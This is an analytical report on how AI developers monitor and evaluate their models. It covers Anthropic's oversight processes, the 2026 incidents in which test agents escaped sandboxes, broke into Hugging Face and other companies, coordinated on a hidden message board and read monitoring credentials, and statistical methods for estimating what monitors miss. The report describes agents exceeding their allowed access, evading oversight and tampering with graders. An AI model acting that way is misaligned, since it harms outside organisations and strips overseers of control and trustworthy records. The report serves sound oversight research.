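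In its roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had stopped routinely running another check, which compared a representative sample of training data and rewards with Claude's constitution, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent repeat also flagged nothing. Dropping it may well be a good use of staff time, although the check and the existing reviews could also have agreed because both missed the same problems.

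Using a monitor's flags to score a model during training can also make the monitor less reliable, because training can then reward behaviour that the monitor misses. This can happen even when a company's teams are well separated. Anthropic modified the new real-time monitor for its riskier training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### More staff and more monitoring

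The August post also describes how Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. The transfer was part of an effort that the security team had started in early April, before the company disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic describes no new reporting line for monitoring or evaluation.

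Anthropic admits that its earlier monitoring effort overlooked evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. After July, it added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations that blocks a model's attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It now also asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor their tests continuously. Evaluators therefore depend on monitoring both for records and to keep their tests from causing harm.

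### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic compiles its findings in Risk Reports, which it introduced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out who prepares and approves the reports. Company specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

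After deciding, they send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps to choose the company's directors. This gives the directors a written record of their own staff's criticisms, which boards often lack, but it arrives too late to influence the decision unless they reopen it. However, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

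One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, approves releases and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Under GAO's standards, a manager would look for ways to divide these duties among several people. Anthropic instead lets staff report anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must also tell the board promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an expanded version of this process that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

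These routes are for breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks the monitor's threshold is too high may have no breach to report, though they could raise the concern in feedback on a Risk Report. To do that well, they would need to read the report's claims about monitoring. Until July, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share it with at least 200 employees, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information has become too sensitive to circulate so widely. As a result, fewer people can compare every claim with what they see at work.

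Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has dramatically accelerated progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, whose organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the Trust did not request a review of the August report and thinks it should request one next time.

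METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is an outside review of one part of the February report. METR had no objection to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommended a larger sample and better questions for the company's surveys of how staff use its models.

Under the policy, reviewers receive an almost unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. The policy does not promise them the transcripts behind the report, so they can find a weak argument more easily than a missing record. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

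### Separate teams, reporting lines and data

A company can put its checkers in a separate team without changing whom they answer to or what they can read. One internal team at Anthropic, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, criticises colleagues' safety work as part of its job. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, together with reviews from this team and from METR. The reporting team did not accept every criticism, but it published the reviews without waiting for agreement. This is good evidence that an internal team could disagree in public, but it does not show who sets the team's budget or whether the team could search the underlying records without help.

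Other evaluation work is closer to training. Anthropic describes one team that develops methods to train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and also tests whether its models remain honest and harmless. Different people in the team may do the two jobs, and a researcher who has trained a model will often know where to look for problems. It is still a form of self-review if the same managers are responsible for both. Anthropic also lists work by its Safeguards team and tests by METR and by government institutes in Britain and the United States, so not all of its evaluation depends on the training team.

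A separate reporting line matters most when a finding would delay a release. The Responsible Scaling Policy creates no team that answers to the board instead of to management. It includes a regular internal review of how the company implements the policy, but does not specify who conducts it. Reviewers who report to the Responsible Scaling Officer would be checking their own manager's work, while reviewers who report to the board would be doing much of what Schuett wants from internal audit.

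Access to data may change the most in the near future. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development work, which the company calls an "eyes on everything" state. AI models would search these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or other models. A central store could make an evaluator far less dependent on the monitoring team, because the evaluator could search it directly instead of asking each team for its logs. But whoever administers the store would control what everyone else can find. The public roadmap does not specify who will administer it or who will be able to search it without the administrator's help.

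## What did company monitoring miss in the agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI recorded its agents' actions in the early summer of 2026, and some of its staff saw agents escape their test environment. But the company did not learn until 20 July that agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion had ended a week earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives dates for the main warning signs and some indication of who saw them.

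The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases were not supposed to have internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package server that had internet access. From May onwards, agents used this server to leave notes for one another, on what OpenAI calls a message board, and then to get onto the internet.

### Who knew what

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw other instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. One team therefore knew of the problem in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew, which is less accurate.

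On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes. They also worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. This diagnosis was largely correct, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and responders did not find evidence of that until July.

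Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Another alert followed, and this time responders found the unauthorised administrator-level access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

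That gap in their knowledge affected the decision to restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, mentions that rebuilding the server had also cleared the message board. But OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later activity while the first board existed. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and built a second board. If leaders had known about the first board, they would have had a reason to ask whether repairing the server was enough.

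The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI reports no alert about it during that time. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, an attack OpenAI treats as separate from the one on Hugging Face. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said it had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

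OpenAI's monitoring had therefore detected an attack on OpenAI, but staff needed evidence from Hugging Face to confirm the attack there. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, which already had the server's name.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI's timeline puts this between the alert on 19 July and the start of the shutdown. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but they should not have been able to read them. If an agent can log in to the tool that monitors it, the tool's later reports are less trustworthy.

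### Why the evaluation continued

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June. One likely reason is that models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so responders may have expected the agents to set off security alerts. In this kind of test, staff need a rule for when an attack has gone beyond the exercise, and OpenAI is only now writing one.

OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Recognising it could require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour). A security engineer who saw the message board might have treated it as a misused server that needed repair. An alignment researcher might have worried more that agents working on separate tasks had found a way to cooperate.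 Nobody seems to have had the job of combining these views before the restart.

OpenAI describes its own responsibility slightly differently in its two publications. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled those signals.

Outsiders have confirmed less about May and June than about July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that investigated the agents' behaviour, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI does not say which. The public account of who saw the earlier signals therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

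### Safeguards missing from the tests

Companies often turn off some safeguards when they measure what a model can do, because a test with a filter that blocks every hacking attempt measures the filter as well as the model. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. The agents also lacked the products' system prompts (standing instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds) and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

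OpenAI later tested how much these safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, running the models with a product's software and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These results are reassuring about the products, but OpenAI still had a reason not to leave every safeguard on, because it would have learned less about what the models could do.

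The need to measure capabilities does not justify leaving out chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not affect the test score unless somebody stops the run. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs for advanced models and on a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the incident occurred, which had the fewest other safeguards. OpenAI says it had historically concentrated on internal coding instead of research workloads.

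### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. It bases this on running monitors on the records of the incident afterwards. It also says that, for its retrospective reviews, it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved.

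Such a test does show that the agents' reasoning contained the evidence and that a monitor could find it. Models had tried to tamper with their outputs and logs to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read. The claimed warning time is also plausible. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so an alert at any time in the first two days would have come more than a day before the breach.

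But a company that has studied an incident for weeks knows what to tell its monitor to look for. The test therefore does not show whether OpenAI's early July monitor, which lacked those improvements, would have caught the same activity. OpenAI could find out by running the older version on the same records. If that version also flagged the activity in time, the main technical failure was that nobody had switched it on for these evaluations. If it did not, wider coverage alone would not have been enough, and the improved monitor may also miss the next unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

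One incident is also a very small sample. Many agents took part, but they shared methods and influenced one another through the message board, so their transcripts are not independent cases. The agents also overloaded a server and wrote openly about what they were doing, and an agent that did neither might be much harder to catch.

To test the monitor on unseen cases, evaluators would freeze it so its developers could not keep adjusting it, then run it on planted cases from outside the team, including some unlike the July incident. This would estimate both its recall on unfamiliar behaviour and its false-alarm rate. OpenAI has published no false-alarm rate for the July test, and improving recall often increases false alarms.

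OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced evaluations of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, and studied how this changes with more reasoning and more training. Besides testing what models reveal in their reasoning, a company would need to test the particular monitor it has deployed and the people who receive its alerts.

The people who respond to alerts matter because OpenAI did receive a warning before the breach. The alert came on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and responders found the right evaluation and the message board. The 9 July page in OpenAI's claim would have prevented the intrusion only if the people who received it had made a different decision from those who handled the June alert.

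The retrospective reviews may be more valuable for what they revealed about training. OpenAI examined millions of past runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded the probing because it helped agents complete their tasks. The records showing these trends predated the evaluation, and reviewing them regularly might have revealed the trends in time to influence the decision to run it.

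### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. For models in the class of its more advanced Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that run its research and setting a common minimum for security monitoring across research environments.

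It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most important change in the plan, because it makes uncertainty a reason to pause. In June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

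These limits would also have shortened the response on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. They might still be too slow if the first alert came during a breach. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from its servers. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually hopes to have fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

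The rule will also be hard to keep if there are many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly pages someone about one harmless session in every 1,000. Responders would receive 100 false pages a day, and spending 30 minutes on each would take 50 hours. They would soon be under pressure to check less carefully.

OpenAI is also centralising its incident response. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. It lists unauthorised communication between agents among the behaviour that may require escalation, so an observation like the one in May or an alert like the one in June should now reach people outside the team that receives it. OpenAI says that the bodies overseeing this work include its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up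 of internal safety leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's plan does not specify whether anyone will review a decision to let a run continue, such as the one in June.

### How Anthropic and Google found out

Anthropic and Google also discovered in 2026 that their models had broken into real companies during cyber evaluations. The table compares how long each developer took to find out. The delays for Anthropic and Google are approximate because these developers have given only the month of some events.

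| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | Delay | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start of the breach | An alert about other activity, then evidence from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Earliest in April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | A review of stored transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | About seven months | A further batch of stored transcripts |
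| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Two to three months | The outside firm that ran the tests |

Anthropic's partial monitoring of its evaluations had not revealed that test machines were connected to the internet, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The connection resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps to run such tests. Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. Staff examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by 24 July.

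The victims had not raised the alarm, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the activity. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, whose security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems. The registry had stopped a small part of the attack, but Anthropic did not learn of the attack until its staff read the transcripts.

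Anthropic's review also missed a case. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that an incident from January went undetected until August. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the automated search that Anthropic ran on the 141,000 transcripts missed it. SecurityWeek reports more specifically that the first review left out a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across while compiling material for METR. If so, the first problem was an incomplete set of records. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

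Google learned about its incidents from Irregular at the end of July, after Irregular had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure the three companies knew, but it did not tell the public because it considered that its model had done the companies no damage. The Wall Street Journal revealed the incidents in September, about four months after they happened.

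ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google says that Gemini stopped in each case once it recognised that it had reached a real company. That is better than continuing, as one of Anthropic's models did, but the credit belongs to the model's training rather than to Google's monitoring, because Google did not know for at least two months that Gemini had entered the companies' systems.

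No public evidence shows that the developers' live monitoring caught any of these intrusions as they happened. Both Anthropic's review and Irregular's warning to Google followed OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had not disclosed that discovery, Anthropic and Google might have taken much longer to learn what their own models had done.

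## How does filtering change what a later evaluator can find?

Anthropic overlooked a break-in when it first searched its stored transcripts, apparently because the search left out a batch. Earlier filters limit what an evaluator can learn from old records by removing data. If someone wrote down the filters' rules, the evaluator can tell why data are missing and sometimes correct for the gap.

Suppose a company stores 1,000,000 transcripts over one quarter, and 200 of them show harmful behaviour. An evaluator later wants to know how common the behaviour is, what it looks like, and what share of it the company's monitor caught.

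### Where filters act

A filter at capture determines what the logging system records. Runs on machines that the system does not cover are missing from the million transcripts, so the evaluator can't tell how common harmful behaviour is across the company.

The system may also record only part of a run. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that researchers discovered only later that AgentHarm's error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Nobody could have discovered this from a log that kept the model's words but not the error messages.

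Cleaning the records can have a similar effect. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. That makes sense for measuring how well a model solves puzzles, but an evaluator looking for harm would want to read the incomplete runs first, because the agent may have crashed its machine or somebody may have stopped it in alarm.

Some companies keep only a random sample. If this company kept 1% of its transcripts, the evaluator would have 10,000. On average, two of them would be harmful, but there is a 13% chance that none would be. Multiplying the number found by 100 gives an unbiased but very rough estimate of the total. The evaluator could not investigate a particular incident, because its transcript would probably be gone, or follow an agent from one session to the next. And if engineers changed the sampling rate during the quarter without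 recording it, the evaluator would not know what to multiply by.

Keyword searches and classifiers keep the records that look relevant. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which a model had refused a cybersecurity task. The search found a few, but when they read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals without any obvious keyword. Different generations of models also refused in different words. An evaluator who received only the matches would have undercounted refusals, and might have mistaken a change in wording between models for a change in behaviour.

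Masking removes details but leaves the rest of the record in place. If a filter replaces every password with the same asterisks, an evaluator can count the transcripts in which the model used a password, but can't tell whether forty of them involve one stolen password or forty different ones. Giving each password its own label, such as "password 17", would show which transcripts involve the same password, but somebody would then have to protect the list that matches labels to passwords.

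A summary leaves out whatever its author, often another AI model, did not consider important. An evaluator who has only the summary cannot check the exact wording or order of events, or look for behaviour that nobody asked the summariser to report. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence of this loss. BenchGuard, a tool that looks for faults in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI), found 91.7% of the faults in one benchmark when it could read full transcripts and 83.3% when it could not. On a second benchmark, for which only summaries were available, the benefit was inconsistent. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the summaries may not be the reason.

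Finally, someone selects the records to hand over. OpenAI, for example, asked its outside investigators to examine a single week in July. Outsiders can at least see the rule when records are selected by date. If a company instead sends the transcripts it considers relevant, the evaluator can describe what is in them but not how common it is, because the evaluator doesn't know how many transcripts the company looked through or why it left the others out. Even a random sample taken at this stage represents only the records that the earlier filters left.

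### Why flags give precision but not recall

The monitor in the example flags 70% of the harmful transcripts and, by mistake, 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 5,139 transcripts, of which 140 are harmful and 4,999 are harmless. Reviewers who read all of them will find that 2.7% are harmful, which is the monitor's precision. They could save time by reading a random sample of 500, of which about 14 would be harmful.

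They cannot work out the monitor's recall by reading only the flagged transcripts. The 140 are the only known harmful transcripts, so a naive calculation would put recall at 100% whether the monitor had missed 60 cases or 60,000. Based on the flagged transcripts alone, the number of misses could be anything from zero to 994,861, the number of unflagged transcripts.

Facebook (2021) stated that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had detected over 97% before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. But it acknowledged that this rate "doesn’t tell us what we are missing", because the total excludes hate speech that nobody noticed.

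Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A screening test is usually cheap, while the definitive test, such as a biopsy, is expensive or unpleasant, so mostly people with abnormal screening results have it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

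However, the 40 patients with normal scans represent 400, so their five cancers represent about 50. Scaling up the patients with abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The scan caught roughly 67 of 117, so its recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was only 57%. Begg and Greenes published this method of correction in 1983, but researchers often overlook the need for it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

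Estimates of precision can also be wrong if reviewers choose which flags to read. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the medical equivalent of precision is unbiased if the screening result alone determines who gets the second test, but not if doctors also consider other information about the patient. Suppose the reviewers have time to read only 500 of the 5,139 flagged transcripts and pick the ones that look most alarming. If 100 of these are harmful, the monitor's precision will seem to be 20% instead of 2.7%.

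*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave its name to a closely related difficulty in computer science, using bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. When researchers test a program that predicts who will fail to return, they can therefore use only the defendants whom judges released, and these are not a random sample. The judge may also have noticed something in court that is not in the file. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one.

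Statistics can solve the problem only under fairly strict conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded details, the chance of a label does not depend on the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of a label. If decision-makers use information outside the record, the paper can give only a range, and only for some measures. A monitor that sends people nothing below its threshold fails the second condition, because nobody will label an unflagged transcript. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers had no information beyond the records.

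In AI monitoring, an unflagged transcript still shows what the model did, and a reviewer can read it later if the company has not deleted it. Bail decisions lack this advantage because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Random samples of unflagged transcripts

An evaluator could look for harmful transcripts that the filter missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones, but a small sample will probably contain none. In the example, 60 of the 994,861 unflagged transcripts are harmful, so a sample of 3,000 has about an 83% chance of missing them all.

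A reviewer who checks 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finds no missed cases still can't rule out a very bad monitor. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for judging claims of operations without complications. If something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 transcripts this limit is 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 missed cases among all the unflagged transcripts, which would mean the monitor's recall was only 12%.

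Finding one harmful transcript would instead make the estimate of recall too low. That transcript would represent 332 others, so the estimate would drop from 100% to 30%. The true figure is 70%, and a sample of 3,000 cannot produce an estimate close to it.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their example, reducing the number of confirmed misses from two to one raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that used swabs patients took themselves. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a large study of heart scans had 32 confirmed misses and a sensitivity of 65%. With 25 or 40 misses, its result would have changed by only three percentage points. A correction is therefore reliable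 only if the reviewers have found a reasonable number of misses, however many records they started with.

A reviewer must read about 50,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 60 missed ones. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of one person's work.

These figures also assume that reviewers make no errors. Mohl and colleagues, who built AI scanners to find faults in benchmarks, allowed for errors when they calculated how many transcripts with no detected faults would rule out a fault rate of 5%. They needed about 75 transcripts if the reviewers were people who catch 80% of faults, and about 120 if the reviewer was a scanner that catches half of them. A perfect reviewer would need 60. By the same reasoning, reviewers who miss a fifth of harmful transcripts would need to read more than 60,000 in the example instead of 50,000.

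Reviewers' false alarms cause more trouble when harm is this rare. If they misjudge one harmless transcript in every 1,000, a sample of 50,000 will yield about 50 false cases and three real ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a standard correction, which they have available for measuring harmful content on Pinterest:

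true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of harmful items the labeller recognises, and *f* is the share of harmless items the labeller wrongly marks as harmful. In the example, *f* is 0.1% and the true rate among unflagged transcripts is 0.006%, so a small error in estimating *f* would be larger than the rate being measured. It would be better for a second person to reread the 53 suspected cases. When Meta measures violations, it may have two people review the same sample and a third settle disagreements.

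Meta estimates the share of all content views that break its rules by sampling views, whether or not anything has flagged them. It measures precision separately, using its own enforcement actions. If a violation is too rare for a proper estimate, Meta publishes an upper limit, such as no more than four views in 10,000. The sample excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, so the figure does not cover harm there. An AI company could publish the same kind of upper limit for its unflagged transcripts and list the traffic it did not sample.

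### Sampling where misses are more likely

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on transcripts the monitor nearly flagged. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the records into groups, samples each group at its own known rate, and gives more weight to findings from groups sampled at lower rates.

Suppose that the 20,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores contain 45 of the 60 misses, and the other 974,861 contain 15. If the evaluator reads 1,500 from each group, the chance of finding at least one miss is about 97%, compared with 17% for a random sample of 3,000. The evaluator will find three or four misses on average. Each transcript read from the high-scoring group represents about 13 in that group, so finding four misses there and none in the other group would give an estimate of 53, close to the true total of 60.

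But the evaluator has read only 1,500 of the low-scoring transcripts. Finding no misses there gives an upper limit of about 1,950, almost twice the limit from the simple random sample. Stratified sampling therefore gives a much better estimate of near misses but a weaker guarantee about harmful behaviour that the monitor scored as ordinary. An evaluator mainly worried about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour should spend more of the reading time on low-scoring transcripts.

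Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest samples items for review every day. Each item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on its risk score from the company's safety models. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4. The score affects only the chance of selection, and a separate labeller decides whether an item breaks the rules. If the scores become less accurate, the estimates become less precise but stay unbiased, because even an item with a very low score has some chance of selection and Pinterest stores the weights it used. Weighting cannot correct for a group of records that had no chance of selection.

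Sampling from separate groups can also bring a substantial benefit when the groups are simple. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested an automated search for paragraphs about wages by drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) favours sampling by score within groups, partly because the groups offer some protection if the scores are badly calibrated.

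Mohl and colleagues used stratified sampling to check AI transcripts, aiming to review 25 that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not from each benchmark. They weighted the results to represent the full set. Recall ranged from 93% when one scanner looked for tasks that a model could pass by guessing to 17% when another looked for broken tools. The 17% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 46%. They wanted about 100 confirmed faults to measure recall well, but found it difficult to collect that many even with stratified sampling. Their reviewers could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding such verdicts from reviewers if possible.

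A company could try to avoid sampling by having a second AI model read every unflagged transcript. Pinterest's language model labels over a million items a day at about a twentieth of the cost of human review, but Pinterest posts are short. Mohl and colleagues note that a single evaluation task can use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The second model could also miss the same 60 transcripts as the monitor, so people would still need to read a sample of the transcripts both had passed.

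### Planted cases and second records

Planted test cases let an evaluator estimate how many cases a monitor misses even when real harmful cases are rare. If the evaluator adds 100 staged harmful transcripts and the monitor flags 70, its recall on them is 70%, give or take nine points. The monitor flagged 140 real cases, and 140 divided by 0.7 is 200, so it probably missed about 60. But if the staged cases are easier to spot than real ones and the monitor flags 90 of them, the same calculation gives only about 16 misses.

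Mohl and colleagues planted faults because real ones were rare in the transcripts they used for development. They used the planted faults to improve the scanners but left them out of the reported results. This was more cautious than using them to measure recall, but it meant they needed enough real faults to estimate recall precisely. An evaluator who can't find enough real cases may have to rely on planted ones, and should then report results separately for each kind of planted case.

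An evaluator can use a second record, made independently of the first, to find misses that nobody thought to stage. Suppose the company's network team keeps its own log of connections to outside servers and, without looking at the monitor's flags, identifies 50 harmful runs. If the monitor flagged 35 of them, its recall is about 70%, and the evaluator has 15 new harmful transcripts to study. A second log can also include runs that the logging system never captured. Maintaining it costs money, and matching its entries to transcripts can take a lot of work if the two systems use different names for the same run.

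The estimate will be too high if the runs that attract the network team's attention are also the easiest for the monitor to catch. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports has this weakness. User complaints have a different weakness. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and that some users do not report content they were looking for. For example, someone who persuades a model to help with a crime is unlikely to report the answer.

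Analysing the same transcripts in a second way takes fewer resources than keeping a second record. Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations with similar content. *Clio* (2024) compares how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group with how concerning the tool rated it. Where the two measures differ, the classifiers may have missed harmful conversations or flagged harmless ones. Anthropic found that they had often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and job applications. The comparison could reveal a whole topic that the classifiers overlook, but it would be much less useful for finding 60 harmful transcripts scattered among large harmless groups, because they would hardly affect any group's average.

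### When the monitor and the evaluation share data

These estimates can become worthless if the monitoring team has already used the same transcripts to improve the monitor. Suppose an evaluator reads 50,000 unflagged transcripts and finds three misses, and the team then adjusts the monitor until it flags all three. The new version may catch many of the other 57 misses or none of them, and the evaluator would have to read a fresh sample of 50,000 transcripts to find out. OpenAI's retrospective test on the July incident had a similar weakness.

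Mohl and colleagues avoided this by finishing their scanners before testing them on held-back transcripts. Two benchmarks supplied material for both development and testing, but no task appeared in both sets. Performance still varied widely between benchmarks. A monitor that does well on held-back coding sessions may therefore do much worse on customer service or scientific research.

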